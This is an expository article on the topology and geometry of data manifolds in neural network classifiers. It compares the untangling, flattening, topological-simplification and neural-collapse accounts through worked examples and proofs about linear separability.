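# Whether Neural Networks Flatten or Untangle Data Manifolds, and What the Topological Evidence Shows

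## Data manifolds, network layers and linear separability

A neural network classifier sorts inputs into classes, such as photographs into cats and dogs or scanned digits into the numerals 0 to 9. A computer stores a photograph as a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel (three per pixel in colour), and a list of n numbers is a point in n-dimensional space. All photographs of cats then make up one cloud of points and all photographs of dogs another. In pixel space, there is usually no flat boundary with every cat on one side and every dog on the other. The network passes the points through a series of layers, each a fairly simple function, and after the last layer a flat boundary can separate them. Researchers have studied this process using topology, the branch of mathematics concerned with properties of shapes that survive stretching and bending. They disagree about how the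 layers change the clouds.

### The manifold hypothesis

The clouds have shapes worth studying only if they do not fill the space around them. A *manifold* is a shape that looks, close up, like flat space of some fixed dimension. A small piece of a circle looks like a line, and a small piece of the Earth's surface looks like a plane. That dimension is the manifold's *intrinsic dimension*, the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on it. The *manifold hypothesis*, as usually stated, is that many datasets of images and text lie on or near a manifold whose dimension is far lower than that of the space around it (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026, *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*).

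Part of the case for the manifold hypothesis needs no experiment. Setting the pixels of an image at random produces static, and practically never a face. Christopher Olah's essay *Neural Networks, Manifolds, and Topology* (2014) points out that many small changes to a photograph, such as shifting the object, enlarging it or dimming the light, trace out a continuous curve of other valid photographs.

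The dSprites dataset of computer-drawn shapes gives an exact example of a data manifold, because its makers know every way in which its images vary. Each image has 64 × 64 pixels, so it is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. Yet within one class, such as the hearts, an image depends on only four numbers: the shape's size, orientation, horizontal position and vertical position. *The Data Manifold under the Microscope* (Koulakis and Seibold, 2026) describes each class as a four-dimensional manifold. Size and the two position coordinates each vary along an interval, while orientation varies around a circle, because a heart rotated through 360 degrees returns to its original image.

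Nobody has such a list of factors for photographs, so researchers estimate how many there are. If data have intrinsic dimension d, the number of neighbours within a small distance r of a point grows like r to the power d, so the distances from each image to its nearest neighbours give an estimate of d. In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021) applied this method to ImageNet, a photograph collection with 150,528 pixel values per image, and estimated an intrinsic dimension between 26 and 43. To check the method, they generated pictures of one dog breed with an image generator, holding all but ten of its input numbers at zero, and got an estimate near ten.

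The exact figures are not very reliable, though. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) lists results from eight estimators on the same 6,742 images of the digit 1 from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each. The estimates range from about 8 to about 85. *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Radio Galaxy Zoo using Diffusion Models* (2025) cites a newer method that gives 66 for the digit 1 and 152 for the digit 9. Schulte and Rügamer show that estimators based on nearest neighbours underestimate the dimension more as the true dimension increases, which would explain part of the spread. Still, 152 is less than a fifth of 784, and all these numbers fit the weak form of the hypothesis, that images occupy a thin part of pixel space. The strong form, that this thin part is a smooth manifold, is less certain. *Token embeddings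 violate the manifold hypothesis* (2025) reports statistical tests that reject it for the points that represent words and word fragments in language models.

A *class manifold* is the set of all inputs of one class, such as every possible cat picture and not only those in the training set, or the image of that set at some layer of a network. In *Topology of Deep Neural Networks*, Naitzat, Zhitnikov and Lim (2020) argue that one should study what the network does to the whole manifold of cat pictures, and that following a single picture through the layers is misguided.

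Different classes plausibly form separate pieces. Brown, Caterini and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data*, observe that one can probably deform any handwritten 2 into any other 2 without leaving the 2s, whereas a path from a 2 to an 8 is likely to pass through images that are neither. They tested this with image generators that turn random numbers into pictures by a continuous function, which cannot make a disconnected set out of a connected one. If the digits are separate, ten generators, one per digit, should therefore do better than a single generator with the same computing budget. On MNIST, the single generator's pictures had an error score of 19.1, compared with 13.5 for one generator per digit and 23.7 for ten generators each trained on a random tenth of the data. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, one generator per class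 did worse than a single generator, which Brown and colleagues attribute to the small number of images in each class.

Some handwritten digits could be either a 4 or a 9, and no classifier is perfect where classes overlap like this. The geometric arguments exclude such cases by treating class manifolds as disjoint.

### What a layer does

A layer takes a point x and computes σ(Wx + b). The first step, computing Wx + b, is an *affine map*. Training adjusts the matrix W and the list of numbers b, which together rotate, stretch, shear, flatten or shift the data as a whole. The second step applies an *activation function* σ to each coordinate separately. The number of output coordinates is the layer's *width*, so a layer of 50 neurons outputs points in 50-dimensional space. Convolutional layers, which many image classifiers use, have the same form because a convolution is an affine map.

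Affine maps never bend a straight line, and a composition of affine maps is itself affine, so all the bending comes from the activation. Four activations matter most for the topological arguments. Here t stands for one coordinate.

| Activation | Formula | One-to-one? |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | max(0, t) | No: every negative t gives 0 |
| Leaky ReLU | t if t ≥ 0, and αt if t < 0, with a small positive α such as 0.2 | Yes |
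| tanh | (exp(t) − exp(−t)) / (exp(t) + exp(−t)) | Yes: it rises steadily from −1 to 1 without reaching either |
| GELU | t·Φ(t), where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t | No: t = −0.5 and t ≈ −1.05 both give about −0.154 |

A function is *one-to-one* if different inputs always give different outputs. Neither ReLU nor GELU is one-to-one. ReLU gives 0 for every negative input. As t decreases from zero, GELU falls to a minimum of about −0.17 near t = −0.75 and then rises back towards zero, so it takes every value between that minimum and zero twice.

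A layer *glues* two different inputs when it sends them to exactly the same output. An activation that is not one-to-one can glue points, but whether it does depends on where the affine map puts the data. If every coordinate of every data point is positive after the affine map, ReLU changes nothing. If the affine map moves a region of the data to where every coordinate is negative, ReLU sends the whole region to the origin.

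### Why the last layer needs a flat boundary

The last layer of a classifier does no bending of its own. For each class i it computes a score sᵢ = wᵢ·x + bᵢ, where x is now the point that the earlier layers have produced. The softmax function then turns the k scores into probabilities,

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(s_k)),

and the network's answer is the class with the highest probability. The denominator is the same for every class and the exponential function always increases, so this is simply the class with the highest score. With two classes, class 1 wins wherever s₁ − s₂ is positive, which means wherever

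(w₁ − w₂)·x + (b₁ − b₂) > 0.

The points at which the left-hand side equals zero form a *hyperplane*, which is a line if x lies in a plane, a plane if x lies in three-dimensional space, and the flat equivalent in higher dimensions. The classifier assigns points on one side to class 1 and points on the other to class 2. With more classes, the same holds for each pair.

*Latent Space Topology Evolution in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2025) defines two sets A and B as *linearly separable* if some nonzero vector w and some number b make w·x + b positive for every x in A and negative for every x in B. A network can classify two class manifolds without error only if its earlier layers map them to linearly separable sets.

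Two compact sets, meaning bounded sets that contain their own edges, are linearly separable exactly when their convex hulls do not meet. The *convex hull* of a set consists of all weighted averages of its points, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. In the plane, it is the region inside a rubber band stretched around the set.

One half of the proof starts with a function w·x + b that is positive on A and negative on B. Its value at a weighted average of points is the same weighted average of its values at those points. It is therefore positive on the whole hull of A and negative on the whole hull of B, so no point can belong to both hulls.

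For the other half, suppose the hulls do not meet. The hull of a compact set is compact, so there is a closest pair of points, p in the hull of A and q in the hull of B, a positive distance apart. Take the hyperplane that perpendicularly bisects the segment from p to q. If the hull of A had a point z on or beyond this hyperplane, it would also contain the segment from p to z. Points on that segment near p are closer to q than p is, which contradicts the choice of p. The same argument applies to B.

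Compactness matters here. For example, the single number 0 and the set of numbers above 0 and up to 1 do not overlap, and neither do their hulls, but any threshold above 0 leaves part of the second set on the wrong side. For images the assumption is a mild one, since pixel values have a minimum and a maximum.

### A disc inside a ring

Olah's essay contains a pair of classes in the plane that a straight line cannot separate even though they are nowhere near touching. Class A is a disc and class B a ring around it:

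A = all points at distance 1/3 or less from the origin

B = all points at a distance from 2/3 to 1 from the origin

(Olah leaves out the edges; including them makes both sets compact.) An empty band of width 1/3 lies between the disc and the ring, so comparing each point's distance from the origin with 1/2 classifies every point correctly. No line can separate the two sets, however, because the convex hull of the ring contains the disc.

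The horizontal line through any point (u, v) of the disc meets the outer edge of the ring at two points, with horizontal coordinates ±√(1 − v²). Since v is at most 1/3 in size, these coordinates are at least 0.94 from zero, while u is at most 1/3 from zero. So (u, v) lies between two points of the ring and is a weighted average of them. The convex hull of the ring is the full disc of radius 1. Any line with the whole ring on one side therefore has the smaller disc on that side too.

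### Homeomorphisms and Betti numbers

A *homeomorphism* is a continuous one-to-one map whose inverse is also continuous. It may stretch, shrink and bend a shape, but it never tears, folds or glues it. A disc and a filled square are homeomorphic, but a circle and a line segment are not, because turning the circle into a segment requires cutting it. In exact arithmetic, tanh and leaky ReLU, applied to each coordinate, are homeomorphisms onto their outputs, but ReLU and GELU are not. An affine map is a homeomorphism onto its outputs if its matrix W sends no two points to the same place.

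*Betti numbers* count features of a shape that no homeomorphism changes. β0 is the number of connected pieces, β1 the number of independent loops that cannot shrink to a point within the shape, and β2 the number of enclosed voids. Naitzat and colleagues call the sum of a shape's Betti numbers its *topological complexity*.

| Shape | β0 | β1 | β2 | Topological complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disc | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
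| Circle | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Sphere (the surface only) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Hollow torus | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |

The hollow torus is the surface of a doughnut. One of its loops runs around the hole and the other around the tube, and the void is the inside of the tube. The ring in Olah's example has the same Betti numbers as the circle. The class of hearts in dSprites also has one piece and one loop, which comes from rotating the heart through a full turn. For photographs the true Betti numbers are unknown, and researchers estimate them from sample points using *persistent homology*, which records the topological features that last over a range of distance scales.

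Homeomorphic shapes have equal Betti numbers, but so do some shapes that are not homeomorphic. A disc and a single point both have Betti numbers 1, 0, 0, although no one-to-one map takes a disc to a point. Betti numbers also do not measure size, thickness or curvature, so a crumpled sheet and a flat one have the same Betti numbers.

### Intrinsic and extrinsic properties

Betti numbers are *intrinsic*, meaning they depend only on the shape itself, whereas linear separability is *extrinsic* because it depends on how two shapes lie in the space around them. Ren and Lim (2026), in *Low-dimensional topology of deep neural networks*, build their work on this distinction, and their main example is a pair of interlocked rings. Ring X is the circle of radius 1 around the origin in the plane of the first two coordinates. Ring Y is the circle of radius 1 around the point (1, 0, 0) in the plane of the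 first and third coordinates. Y passes through the origin, which is the centre of X, and through the point (2, 0, 0), which lies outside X, so the rings cannot be pulled apart without breaking one of them. A plane cannot separate them either, because the origin lies both on Y and in the convex hull of X.

If Y slides five units along the first axis, it no longer touches the convex hull of X, and the plane where the first coordinate equals 3 separates the rings. The *linking number*, which counts how many times one closed curve winds around another, changes from 1 (or −1, depending on the directions chosen along the curves) to 0. The Betti numbers stay the same, with one piece and one loop for each ring and two pieces and two loops for the pair.

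Likewise, moving the disc five units to the right, out of the ring, allows a line to separate the two classes without changing the shape of either. Betti numbers computed for each class separately therefore do not determine whether two classes are linearly separable, and a network could in principle separate its classes without changing any Betti number.

Any layer before the last can change each class manifold's position, its shape, or both. Do trained networks make the classes linearly separable by moving the manifolds apart, flattening each one, removing its holes and joining its separate pieces, or shrinking it towards a point?

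## Untangling, flattening, simplifying and collapsing are different claims

Researchers have proposed that neural networks *untangle*, *flatten*, *topologically simplify* or *collapse* class manifolds. These claims concern different properties of the manifolds, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another. The terms are easy to confuse. For example, Brahma, Wu and She (2016) argue in *Why Deep Learning Works* that networks flatten data, but the paper's subtitle is "A Manifold Disentanglement Perspective".

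### Untangling

Untangling began as an idea about the brain. DiCarlo and Cox (2007), in *Untangling invariant object recognition*, asked how people and monkeys recognise a face although its position, size, pose and lighting keep changing. About one million nerve cells carry the image out of the eye, so each glimpse of the face is a point in a space of about a million dimensions. All possible glimpses of one face form a curved surface, which DiCarlo and Cox call an object manifold. Two object manifolds, such as those of two faces, are tangled if no flat boundary separates them. DiCarlo and Cox compare such a pair to "two sheets of paper crumpled together". The manifolds do not cross, so the signal from the eye contains enough information to tell the two faces apart, though not with a flat boundary.

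DiCarlo and Cox found with collaborators that a linear classifier could tell an object's category from the activity of about 200 neurons in a monkey's inferotemporal (IT) cortex, the highest stage of the visual pathway for object recognition. The same classifier failed on a simulated population of equal size from V1, an early stage. So the brain seems to make objects linearly separable, but this result doesn't show what happens to the shape of each manifold.

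Christopher Olah brought the word "untangling" to artificial networks in *Neural Networks, Manifolds, and Topology*, where a classifier's task is "to separate a bunch of tangled manifolds". The essay also has a stricter sense of untangling. If every layer is a homeomorphism, one can animate the data's passage through the network as a continuous deformation of the surrounding space, which Olah calls "a procedure for untangling links". This is like undoing a pair of shoelaces without cutting them or passing one through the other. Untangling in this strict sense preserves every Betti number.

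In the wider sense, used by DiCarlo and Cox, untangling two classes means rearranging them until they are linearly separable, whatever happens to the shape of each. Any network that classifies without error has done this by its last layer. The main disagreement is about how networks do it, though how gradually it happens is also open to dispute.

The requirement depends on the last layer being linear. Olah suspected that linear separability was too much to demand, and replaced the last layer of some MNIST networks with a rule that classifies each image by its nearest neighbours among the training images. The networks' test error of 1% fell by 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points. A nearest-neighbour rule can classify points on crumpled sheets correctly if each point's nearest neighbours are on its own sheet.

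### Flattening

DiCarlo and Cox also proposed that the brain could untangle its object manifolds by flattening them. They simulated two populations of 500 IT neurons, both of which separated the images of two faces. In one population, each neuron preferred one of the faces but also responded more strongly to some poses, positions and sizes than to others. The two manifolds became flattened, aligned sheets, and the pose of the face could still be decoded from the neurons' responses. In the other population, each neuron responded to its preferred face regardless of pose, which shrank each manifold to a point and destroyed the information about pose. DiCarlo and Cox thought the flattened version more realistic because real IT neurons tolerate only limited changes in an object's position and size. However, they chose the neurons' responses by hand and did not know how to compute such responses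 from real images. The simulation therefore illustrates two possible end states but is not evidence that any system reaches them.

For artificial networks, *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* (2016) describes flattening as an attractive intuition, popular in both machine learning and neuroscience, that was hard to formalise and therefore hard to test. The same year, Brahma and colleagues called it the "flattening hypothesis" and proposed ways to measure the effect, which they described as the "flattening of manifold-shaped data in higher layers".

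*Flattening* a manifold M means bringing it closer to lying in a flat subspace of its own dimension, as unrolling a poster does. For points p and q on M, let d(p, q) be the length of the shortest path between them that stays on M. This is never less than the straight-line distance |p − q|, and flattening brings d(p, q) closer to |p − q|. On a circle of radius 1, for example, opposite points are 2 apart in a straight line and π ≈ 3.14 apart along the circle.

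A manifold with a hole can meet one part of this definition but not the other. The ring in Olah's example already lies in a plane, but the points (−2/3, 0) and (2/3, 0) on its inner edge are 1.33 apart in a straight line and 2π/3 ≈ 2.09 apart along the shortest path within the ring, which follows that edge halfway round.

If the distance d(p, q) along a manifold M equals the straight-line distance |p − q| for every pair of points, then the segment between any two points lies inside M, so M is convex. Two disjoint compact classes that are flat in this strict sense are always linearly separable, because both are convex. Most discussion of flattening concerns curvature, which describes how a manifold bends near each point. Holes do not affect curvature, and zero curvature does not guarantee separability.

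*Representation Learning via Manifold Flattening and Reconstruction* (2023) gives a reason to expect flattening: if the last layer of a successful network is linear, the earlier layers must already have "linearized" the problem. This supports only part of the conclusion, because a linear last layer requires only that a hyperplane separate the classes, which is possible however crumpled each class is.

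### Simplifying topology

Naitzat and colleagues write in their abstract, "Neural networks operate by changing topology". They mean that the Betti numbers of each class manifold fall as it passes through the layers, nearly always to β0 = 1 and all others 0. A class that begins as several pieces with several holes therefore nearly always ends as a single piece with none. They credit Olah's essay with inspiring their work but write that it "stopped short of making the leap to topology-changing maps".

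Under strict untangling, a ring remains a ring however far the network moves or stretches it. To remove the hole, some layer must send different points to the same point, since a continuous one-to-one map of a compact set is a homeomorphism onto its image. Beshkov (2025), in *A Quotient Homology Theory of Representation in Neural Networks*, shows that a ReLU network can do this in only two ways. The network divides its input space into convex regions and applies a single affine map within each. It can map a region into fewer dimensions, as ReLU does when it sends every negative number to 0, or it can map different regions to overlapping images, as the absolute value does with the two halves of the number line.

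Gluing does not always change Betti numbers, however. Squashing a disc to a point leaves them as they were.

### Collapsing

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied what happens when training continues after a network already classifies every training image correctly. They looked at the activations that enter the final linear layer. Write h for the activation of a training image and μ_c for the average activation of its class c. The within-class covariance is the matrix

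Σ_W = average of (h − μ_c)(h − μ_c)ᵀ over all training images.

The diagonal entries of the within-class covariance matrix Σ_W add up to the average squared distance between an activation and its class mean, so Σ_W is zero only if all training images in each class have the same activation. Papyan and colleagues reported that Σ_W tends to zero as training progresses, which they called *variability collapse*.

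The shrinking of each class's features towards their mean, just before the final layer, is one of four effects together called *neural collapse*. The class means, measured from the average of all the means, also tend towards equal lengths and the widest possible equal angles. For C classes the cosine of the angle tends to −1/(C − 1), which puts two classes in opposite directions, three at the corners of an equilateral triangle, and ten about 96 degrees apart. The weight vectors of the final layer line up with the class means, and the network comes to assign each input to the class whose mean is nearest to the input's features.

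Choosing the nearest mean is itself a linear rule. For an activation x,

|x − μ_c|² = |x|² − 2μ_c·x + |μ_c|²,

and |x|² is the same for every class. The nearest mean therefore belongs to the class with the highest score 2μ_c·x − |μ_c|², which has the form w·x + b. It follows that classes that have collapsed to distinct points are always separable by a linear last layer, wherever the points are.

Papyan and colleagues describe how one layer changes during training, whereas the accounts of flattening and simplification describe changes from layer to layer in a trained network. Papyan's group also measured only training images, while a class manifold contains every possible image of the class, including those between the training images.

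Collapse is a limit that training approaches, and shrinking a class does not change its topology before that limit is reached. If a network shrinks a ring to a thousandth of its size, the ring's covariance falls by a factor of a million, but the ring still has its hole. A class's size matters only relative to the distances between classes, since shrinking the whole space uniformly would reduce Σ_W without making the classes easier to separate.

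### Three ways to separate the disc from the ring

The disc of radius 1/3 and the ring around it illustrate the differences, because several different maps can separate the two. For the similar case of two concentric circles, Naitzat and colleagues sketch one solution that folds the plane and another that uses a third dimension. Olah notes that a third neuron makes the disc and the ring easy to separate.

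Lifting the plane into three dimensions with z = x² + y² bends it into a bowl. On the disc, z is at most 1/9 ≈ 0.11, and on the ring it is at least 4/9 ≈ 0.44, so the plane z = 1/4 separates them. Dropping z recovers the original points, so the lift glues no points together and the ring keeps its hole. The lift also makes the disc less flat. The opposite edge points (−1/3, 0) and (1/3, 0) are still 0.667 apart in a straight line, but the shortest path between them on the disc now runs through the bottom of the bowl and is 0.713 long, up from 0.667. The lift thus untangles the classes without flattening or simplifying them.

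A fold sends (x, y) to (|x|, |y|), which lays all four quadrants on top of one another. The disc becomes a quarter-disc and the ring a quarter-ring. The sum of the new coordinates, s = |x| + |y|, is at most √2/3 ≈ 0.471 on the disc. On the ring it is at least 0.667, because |x| + |y| is never less than the distance from the origin. The line s = 0.57 therefore separates the classes. A quarter-ring has no hole, so the fold reduces the ring's β1 from 1 to 0.

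A collapse is possible too. Let r be the distance from the origin and compute

ReLU(3r − 1) − ReLU(3r − 2).

For r up to 1/3, both terms are zero. Between 1/3 and 2/3, only the first is positive, and the result rises from 0 to 1. Beyond 2/3, both terms grow at the same rate, so the result stays at 1. The whole disc maps to 0 and the whole ring to 1. This loses each point's direction from the origin, which the lift preserves and the fold preserves up to reflection.

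| Solution | Dimensions afterwards | β0 and β1 of the ring | Greatest distance across the ring | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original) | 2 | 1 and 1 | 2 | No line works |
| Lift | 3 | 1 and 1 | 2 | z = 1/4 |
| Fold | 2 | 1 and 0 | 1.41 | Coordinates sum to 0.57 |
| Collapse | 1 | 1 and 0 | 0 | 1/2 |

ReLU networks compute piecewise linear functions, so they can only approximate x² + y² and r. But they can compute the fold exactly, because |t| = ReLU(t) + ReLU(−t), and a small network that uses this identity illustrates three of the accounts in turn.

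The first layer has four neurons, which compute ReLU(x), ReLU(−x), ReLU(y) and ReLU(−y). Their sum is s. This layer maps no two points to the same point, since x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) and likewise for y, so the ring still has its hole in four-dimensional space. But the classes are already linearly separable there, by the hyperplane s = 0.57.

The second layer has two neurons, which compute ReLU(10s − 5) and ReLU(10s − 6). Both are zero on the disc, because s is below 0.5 there. Both are positive on the ring, whose image is a straight segment from about (1.67, 0.67) to (9.14, 8.14). The hole is gone, but the ring has not collapsed, because the segment is about 10.6 long, five times the width of the original ring.

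The output is the first neuron minus the second, which is 0 at every point of the disc and 1 at every point of the ring.

Someone tracking Betti numbers would conclude that the second layer solved the problem, but someone fitting a hyperplane at each layer would find it already solved after the first. Both sets of measurements would be correct. The weights in this example are hand-picked, and training might well find others, but the example shows that a loss of topology in a trained network need not cause its accuracy.

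### Classes that fit one account and not another

The interlocked rings of the previous section become linearly separable once one of them slides far enough away from the other. Each ring keeps its loop, curvature and size, so data can become linearly separable without being simplified, flattened or collapsed.

Two interleaved half-moons are the opposite case, with simple topology but no separating line. Let the upper moon be the half of the circle of radius 1 around the origin where y ≥ 0, and the lower moon the half of the circle of radius 1 around (1, 1/2) where y ≤ 1/2. The moons do not touch, and each is a single arc with no hole, so its Betti numbers are already as low as they can be. No line separates them because the lower moon's left tip, at (0, 1/2), is inside the convex hull of the upper moon. A network that classifies the moons has no topology to simplify and must separate them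 another way, such as by sliding the lower moon down one unit.

Zero curvature is not enough for linear separability either. The disc and the ring both lie flat in a plane, but no straight line separates them. Olah's essay also contains a one-dimensional version, in which class A is the interval from −1/3 to 1/3 and class B consists of the intervals from −1 to −2/3 and from 2/3 to 1. Every interval is straight, but A lies between the two pieces of B, so no single threshold separates the classes.

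For some data, flattening is all that a network needs to do. A Swiss roll is a sheet rolled into a spiral, like the cake. Consider the sheet of points

(t cos 2πt, t sin 2πt, h),

where t counts turns from the centre and is also the distance from the axis, and the height h runs from 0 to 1. Let the inner class have t between 1 and 1.9, and the outer class t between 2 and 3. The outer class makes a full turn at a distance of at least 2 from the axis, so its convex hull contains the whole inner class, and no plane separates the two.

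Unrolling the sheet without stretching it sends each point to (ℓ, h), where ℓ is the distance along the spiral from the inner edge. The inner class occupies lengths from 0 to about 8.3 and the outer class those from about 9.5 to 25.2, so the line ℓ = 9 separates them. The sheet's inner edge and the point one turn further out were 1 apart in a straight line before unrolling and are 9.5 apart afterward, which was always their distance along the sheet. Unrolling doesn't glue points together or shrink the sheet, and each class has Betti numbers 1, 0, 0 before and after.

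### What each account predicts

The accounts also differ on linking. Ren and Lim prove that linearly separable curves always have linking number zero, because each curve can shrink to a point on its own side of the hyperplane without meeting the other. Simplification also gives linking number zero, since a closed curve in a class without holes can shrink to a point inside that class. Flat classes can still be linked. The two interlocked rings each lie in a plane, and they stay interlocked when widened slightly into flat bands. Ren and Lim treat filling holes and unlinking as separate abilities because some kinds of network can do one but not the other.

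*Data Representations' Study of Latent Image Manifolds* (2023) reports that curvature in trained image classifiers rises with depth, levels off and rises again. This pattern is hard to reconcile with steady flattening but compatible with a lift. *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* reports that inspection of the feature layers of artificial networks and of IT cortex does not support neural collapse. Neither observation is evidence about whether Betti numbers fall.

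| Account | Betti numbers of each class | Linking number | Curvature | Size of each class | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untangling | No claim | Zero by the last layer | No claim | No claim | A linear classifier does no better on later layers than on earlier ones |
| Flattening | No claim, unless flatness is strict | No claim, unless flatness is strict | Falls towards zero | No claim | Curvature stays level or rises with depth |
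| Simplifying topology | Fall to 1, 0, 0 | Zero once the holes have gone | No claim | No claim | An accurate network's last layers still contain classes with holes or several pieces |
| Collapsing | 1, 0, 0 in the limit, no claim before it | Zero once the classes are small and far apart | No claim | Shrinks towards zero relative to the distances between class means | After long training, the spread within classes is still comparable to the distances between their means |

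## Separating classes without changing their topology

Researchers sometimes present the simplification of topology as something a classifier cannot avoid. The argument has four premises:

1. At the input, at least one class has complicated topology, such as a ring with its hole.
2. A classifier without errors makes its classes linearly separable before the last layer.
3. Linearly separable classes have simple topology.
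4. A homeomorphism leaves the topology of a class unchanged.

If all of these hold, some layer is not a homeomorphism and must glue points together. *Topological Understanding of Neural Networks, a survey* (2023) applies this argument to the disc and the ring. With a smooth activation, the ring's β1 stays 1, "which means, no linear boundary can separate the two classes completely". Beshkov and Einevoll's *A rank decomposition for the topological classification of neural representations* (2024) gives classification as an example of tasks "demanding non-homeomorphic mappings for optimal solutions".

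Nobody knows whether classes of photographs have complicated topology to begin with. More importantly, separable classes need not have simple topology. Two hollow tori on opposite sides of a plane have a combined topological complexity of 8, yet the plane separates them perfectly. *Constructive Bounds for the Topological Expressivity of Neural Networks* (Beshkov, 2026) credits this point to *On the Topological Expressive Power of Neural Networks* (Petri and Leitão, 2020), which studies the topology of the boundary between classes. A linear classifier depends only on which side of a hyperplane each point lies, so holes in a class make no difference to it.

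In *Topological Expressiveness of Neural Networks* (2021), a thesis that Petri supervised, Leitão makes the same argument with two circles, which are hard to tell apart only when they are concentric. Leitão disagrees with Naitzat and colleagues, concluding that classes can be simpler without being untangled, as the half-moons in the previous section illustrate.

Leitão instead calls a problem linearly separable when its decision boundary has trivial topology. The half-moons are a counterexample to this definition too, because the S-shaped curve that separates them is topologically a line.

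### Networks made of homeomorphisms

Some networks preserve topology at every layer, so they offer a direct test of the argument. In *Neural Networks, Manifolds, and Topology*, Olah proves that a tanh layer with N inputs and N outputs is a homeomorphism onto its image if its weight matrix W is invertible. Multiplying by W, adding b and applying tanh to each coordinate are all continuous, and one can undo each of them continuously. If y = tanh(Wx + b), then

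x = W⁻¹(artanh(y) − b).

A tanh layer with an invertible weight matrix maps its input space homeomorphically onto the open cube of points with all coordinates between −1 and 1. A network of any depth built from such layers is also a homeomorphism onto its image. This remains true for any continuous one-to-one activation, including leaky ReLU.

Olah then shows that no network of this type with only two neurons per hidden layer can separate the disc from the ring. In the essay's brief proof, a layer that is a homeomorphism leaves the disc surrounded by the ring, and a layer with a singular weight matrix makes the two overlap. Both steps can be made precise.

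Suppose first that every weight matrix is invertible and that a line separates the images of the two classes under F, the map that the hidden layers compute. Then some function g(x) = w·F(x) + c is negative on the disc and positive on the ring. Let D be the filled disc of radius 5/6, whose edge lies in the ring. Since D is compact, g has a lowest value on it, at some point p. That value is negative, so p is not on the edge. But F maps open sets to open sets, as every continuous one-to-one map from the plane to itself does. The image of a small neighbourhood of p inside D therefore contains points on every side of F(p), so g takes a lower value somewhere in that neighbourhood, which contradicts the choice of p.

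If some weight matrix is singular, let W be the first one, and let G be the map that the earlier layers compute. There is a nonzero vector v with Wv = 0, so the layer's output is constant along any line in the direction v. Consider the line through G(0), the image of the disc's centre. The set G(D) is bounded, so the line must leave it, and it can leave only through the image of D's edge. Since that edge belongs to the ring, the layer sends the disc's centre and a point of the ring to the same output, and no later layer can separate them. A layer with one neuron fails for the same reason.

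A third neuron makes separation possible and, like the lift in the previous section, leaves the topology unchanged. For example, the neurons can compute tanh(uᵢ·x + 0.66), where u₁, u₂ and u₃ are unit vectors in the plane, 120 degrees apart. This layer is one-to-one because its 3 × 2 weight matrix has rank 2, so the ring still has β1 = 1. The sum of the three outputs is at least 1.66 on the disc and at most 1.52 on the ring, so the plane where the sum equals 1.6 separates them. The 2023 survey is right that two neurons per layer are too few, but wrong about the reason, since three neurons separate the classes without changing β1.

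The obstacle to separating the disc from the ring with a straight line is the space around them. Any boundary between them in the plane contains a closed curve, and a straight line contains none, so no continuous one-to-one map of the plane into itself can turn such a boundary into a line. With three neurons, the plane can become a curved surface in three-dimensional space, which a flat plane can cut along a closed curve. Naitzat and colleagues observe that the boundary between their classes starts with complicated topology and ends as a hyperplane. This change doesn't require gluing points together.

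### Isotopy and the assumptions behind the theorems

Olah's essay also formalizes the continuous deformation of space mentioned in the previous section as an *ambient isotopy*, a continuous family of homeomorphisms of the space that starts with the identity map and ends with a given map. Olah proves that a tanh layer of equal input and output width is the end of such a deformation if its weight matrix W is invertible, the layer has more than one neuron, and its neurons may be reordered.

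The proof deforms each step of the layer separately:

- Invertible matrices with positive determinant form a connected set, so a path of them leads from the identity matrix to W. If the determinant of W is negative, swapping two neurons makes it positive, which is why the theorem needs at least two neurons.
- The shift by b grows gradually, as x + tb with t running from 0 to 1.
- The activation enters as (1 − t)x + t·tanh(x), which increases with x at every stage and so never sends two points to the same place.

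Layers of this kind can move two interlocked rings about in three-dimensional space but never pull them apart.

Common image classifiers violate these assumptions because they use ReLU and many of their layers have fewer outputs than inputs. A layer that narrows from 784 neurons to 100 always maps some distinct points in the 784-dimensional space to the same output, but the data may contain no such pair. If the data lie on a compact smooth manifold of dimension d, almost every linear map to 2d + 1 or more dimensions is one-to-one on that manifold.

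The theorems also assume exact arithmetic. With the 32-bit numbers common in machine learning, tanh(10) and tanh(11) both round to exactly 1. Leitão points out that computers therefore do not compute exact homeomorphisms, and that topology can change in practice even in a tanh network.

### One extra dimension is always enough

The third neuron is an example of a general result. Yang, Zhou and Zhou (2026), in *Relocation of compact sets in ℝⁿ by diffeomorphisms and linear separability*, state that any finite number of disjoint compact sets in n dimensions become linearly separable after a smooth embedding into n + 1 dimensions. An *embedding* is a homeomorphism onto its image, and a smooth embedding also does not collapse any direction to zero at any point. The sets need not be manifolds, and their Betti numbers can be arbitrarily large.

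Yang and colleagues leave the general proof to the reader, but the map they use for a pair of interlocked rings proves the case of two classes. Let A and B be disjoint compact sets. Then there is a smooth function ψ that equals 0 on A and 1 on B. A continuous version is easy to write down:

ψ(x) = dist(x, A) / (dist(x, A) + dist(x, B)),

where dist is the distance to the nearest point of the set. The denominator is never zero, because no point belongs to both sets. Standard bump functions give a smooth version. Now attach ψ to the original coordinates:

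E(x) = (x, ψ(x)).

Dropping the last coordinate recovers x, so E is one-to-one and its inverse is continuous. E is also smooth, and its derivative is one-to-one because the first n coordinates of E are x. E(A) lies at height 0 and E(B) at height 1, so the hyperplane at height 1/2 separates them.

For m classes, let ψ equal i on class i and call the last coordinate z. The linear scores sᵢ = 2iz − i² then classify every point correctly, because on class i the score of any other class j is lower than sᵢ by (i − j)².

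On the disc, the ring and the gap between them, the distance formula gives the same function that collapsed each class to a point in the previous section. Replacing the original coordinates with this function removes the ring's hole, but adding it as an extra coordinate preserves the topology of both classes.

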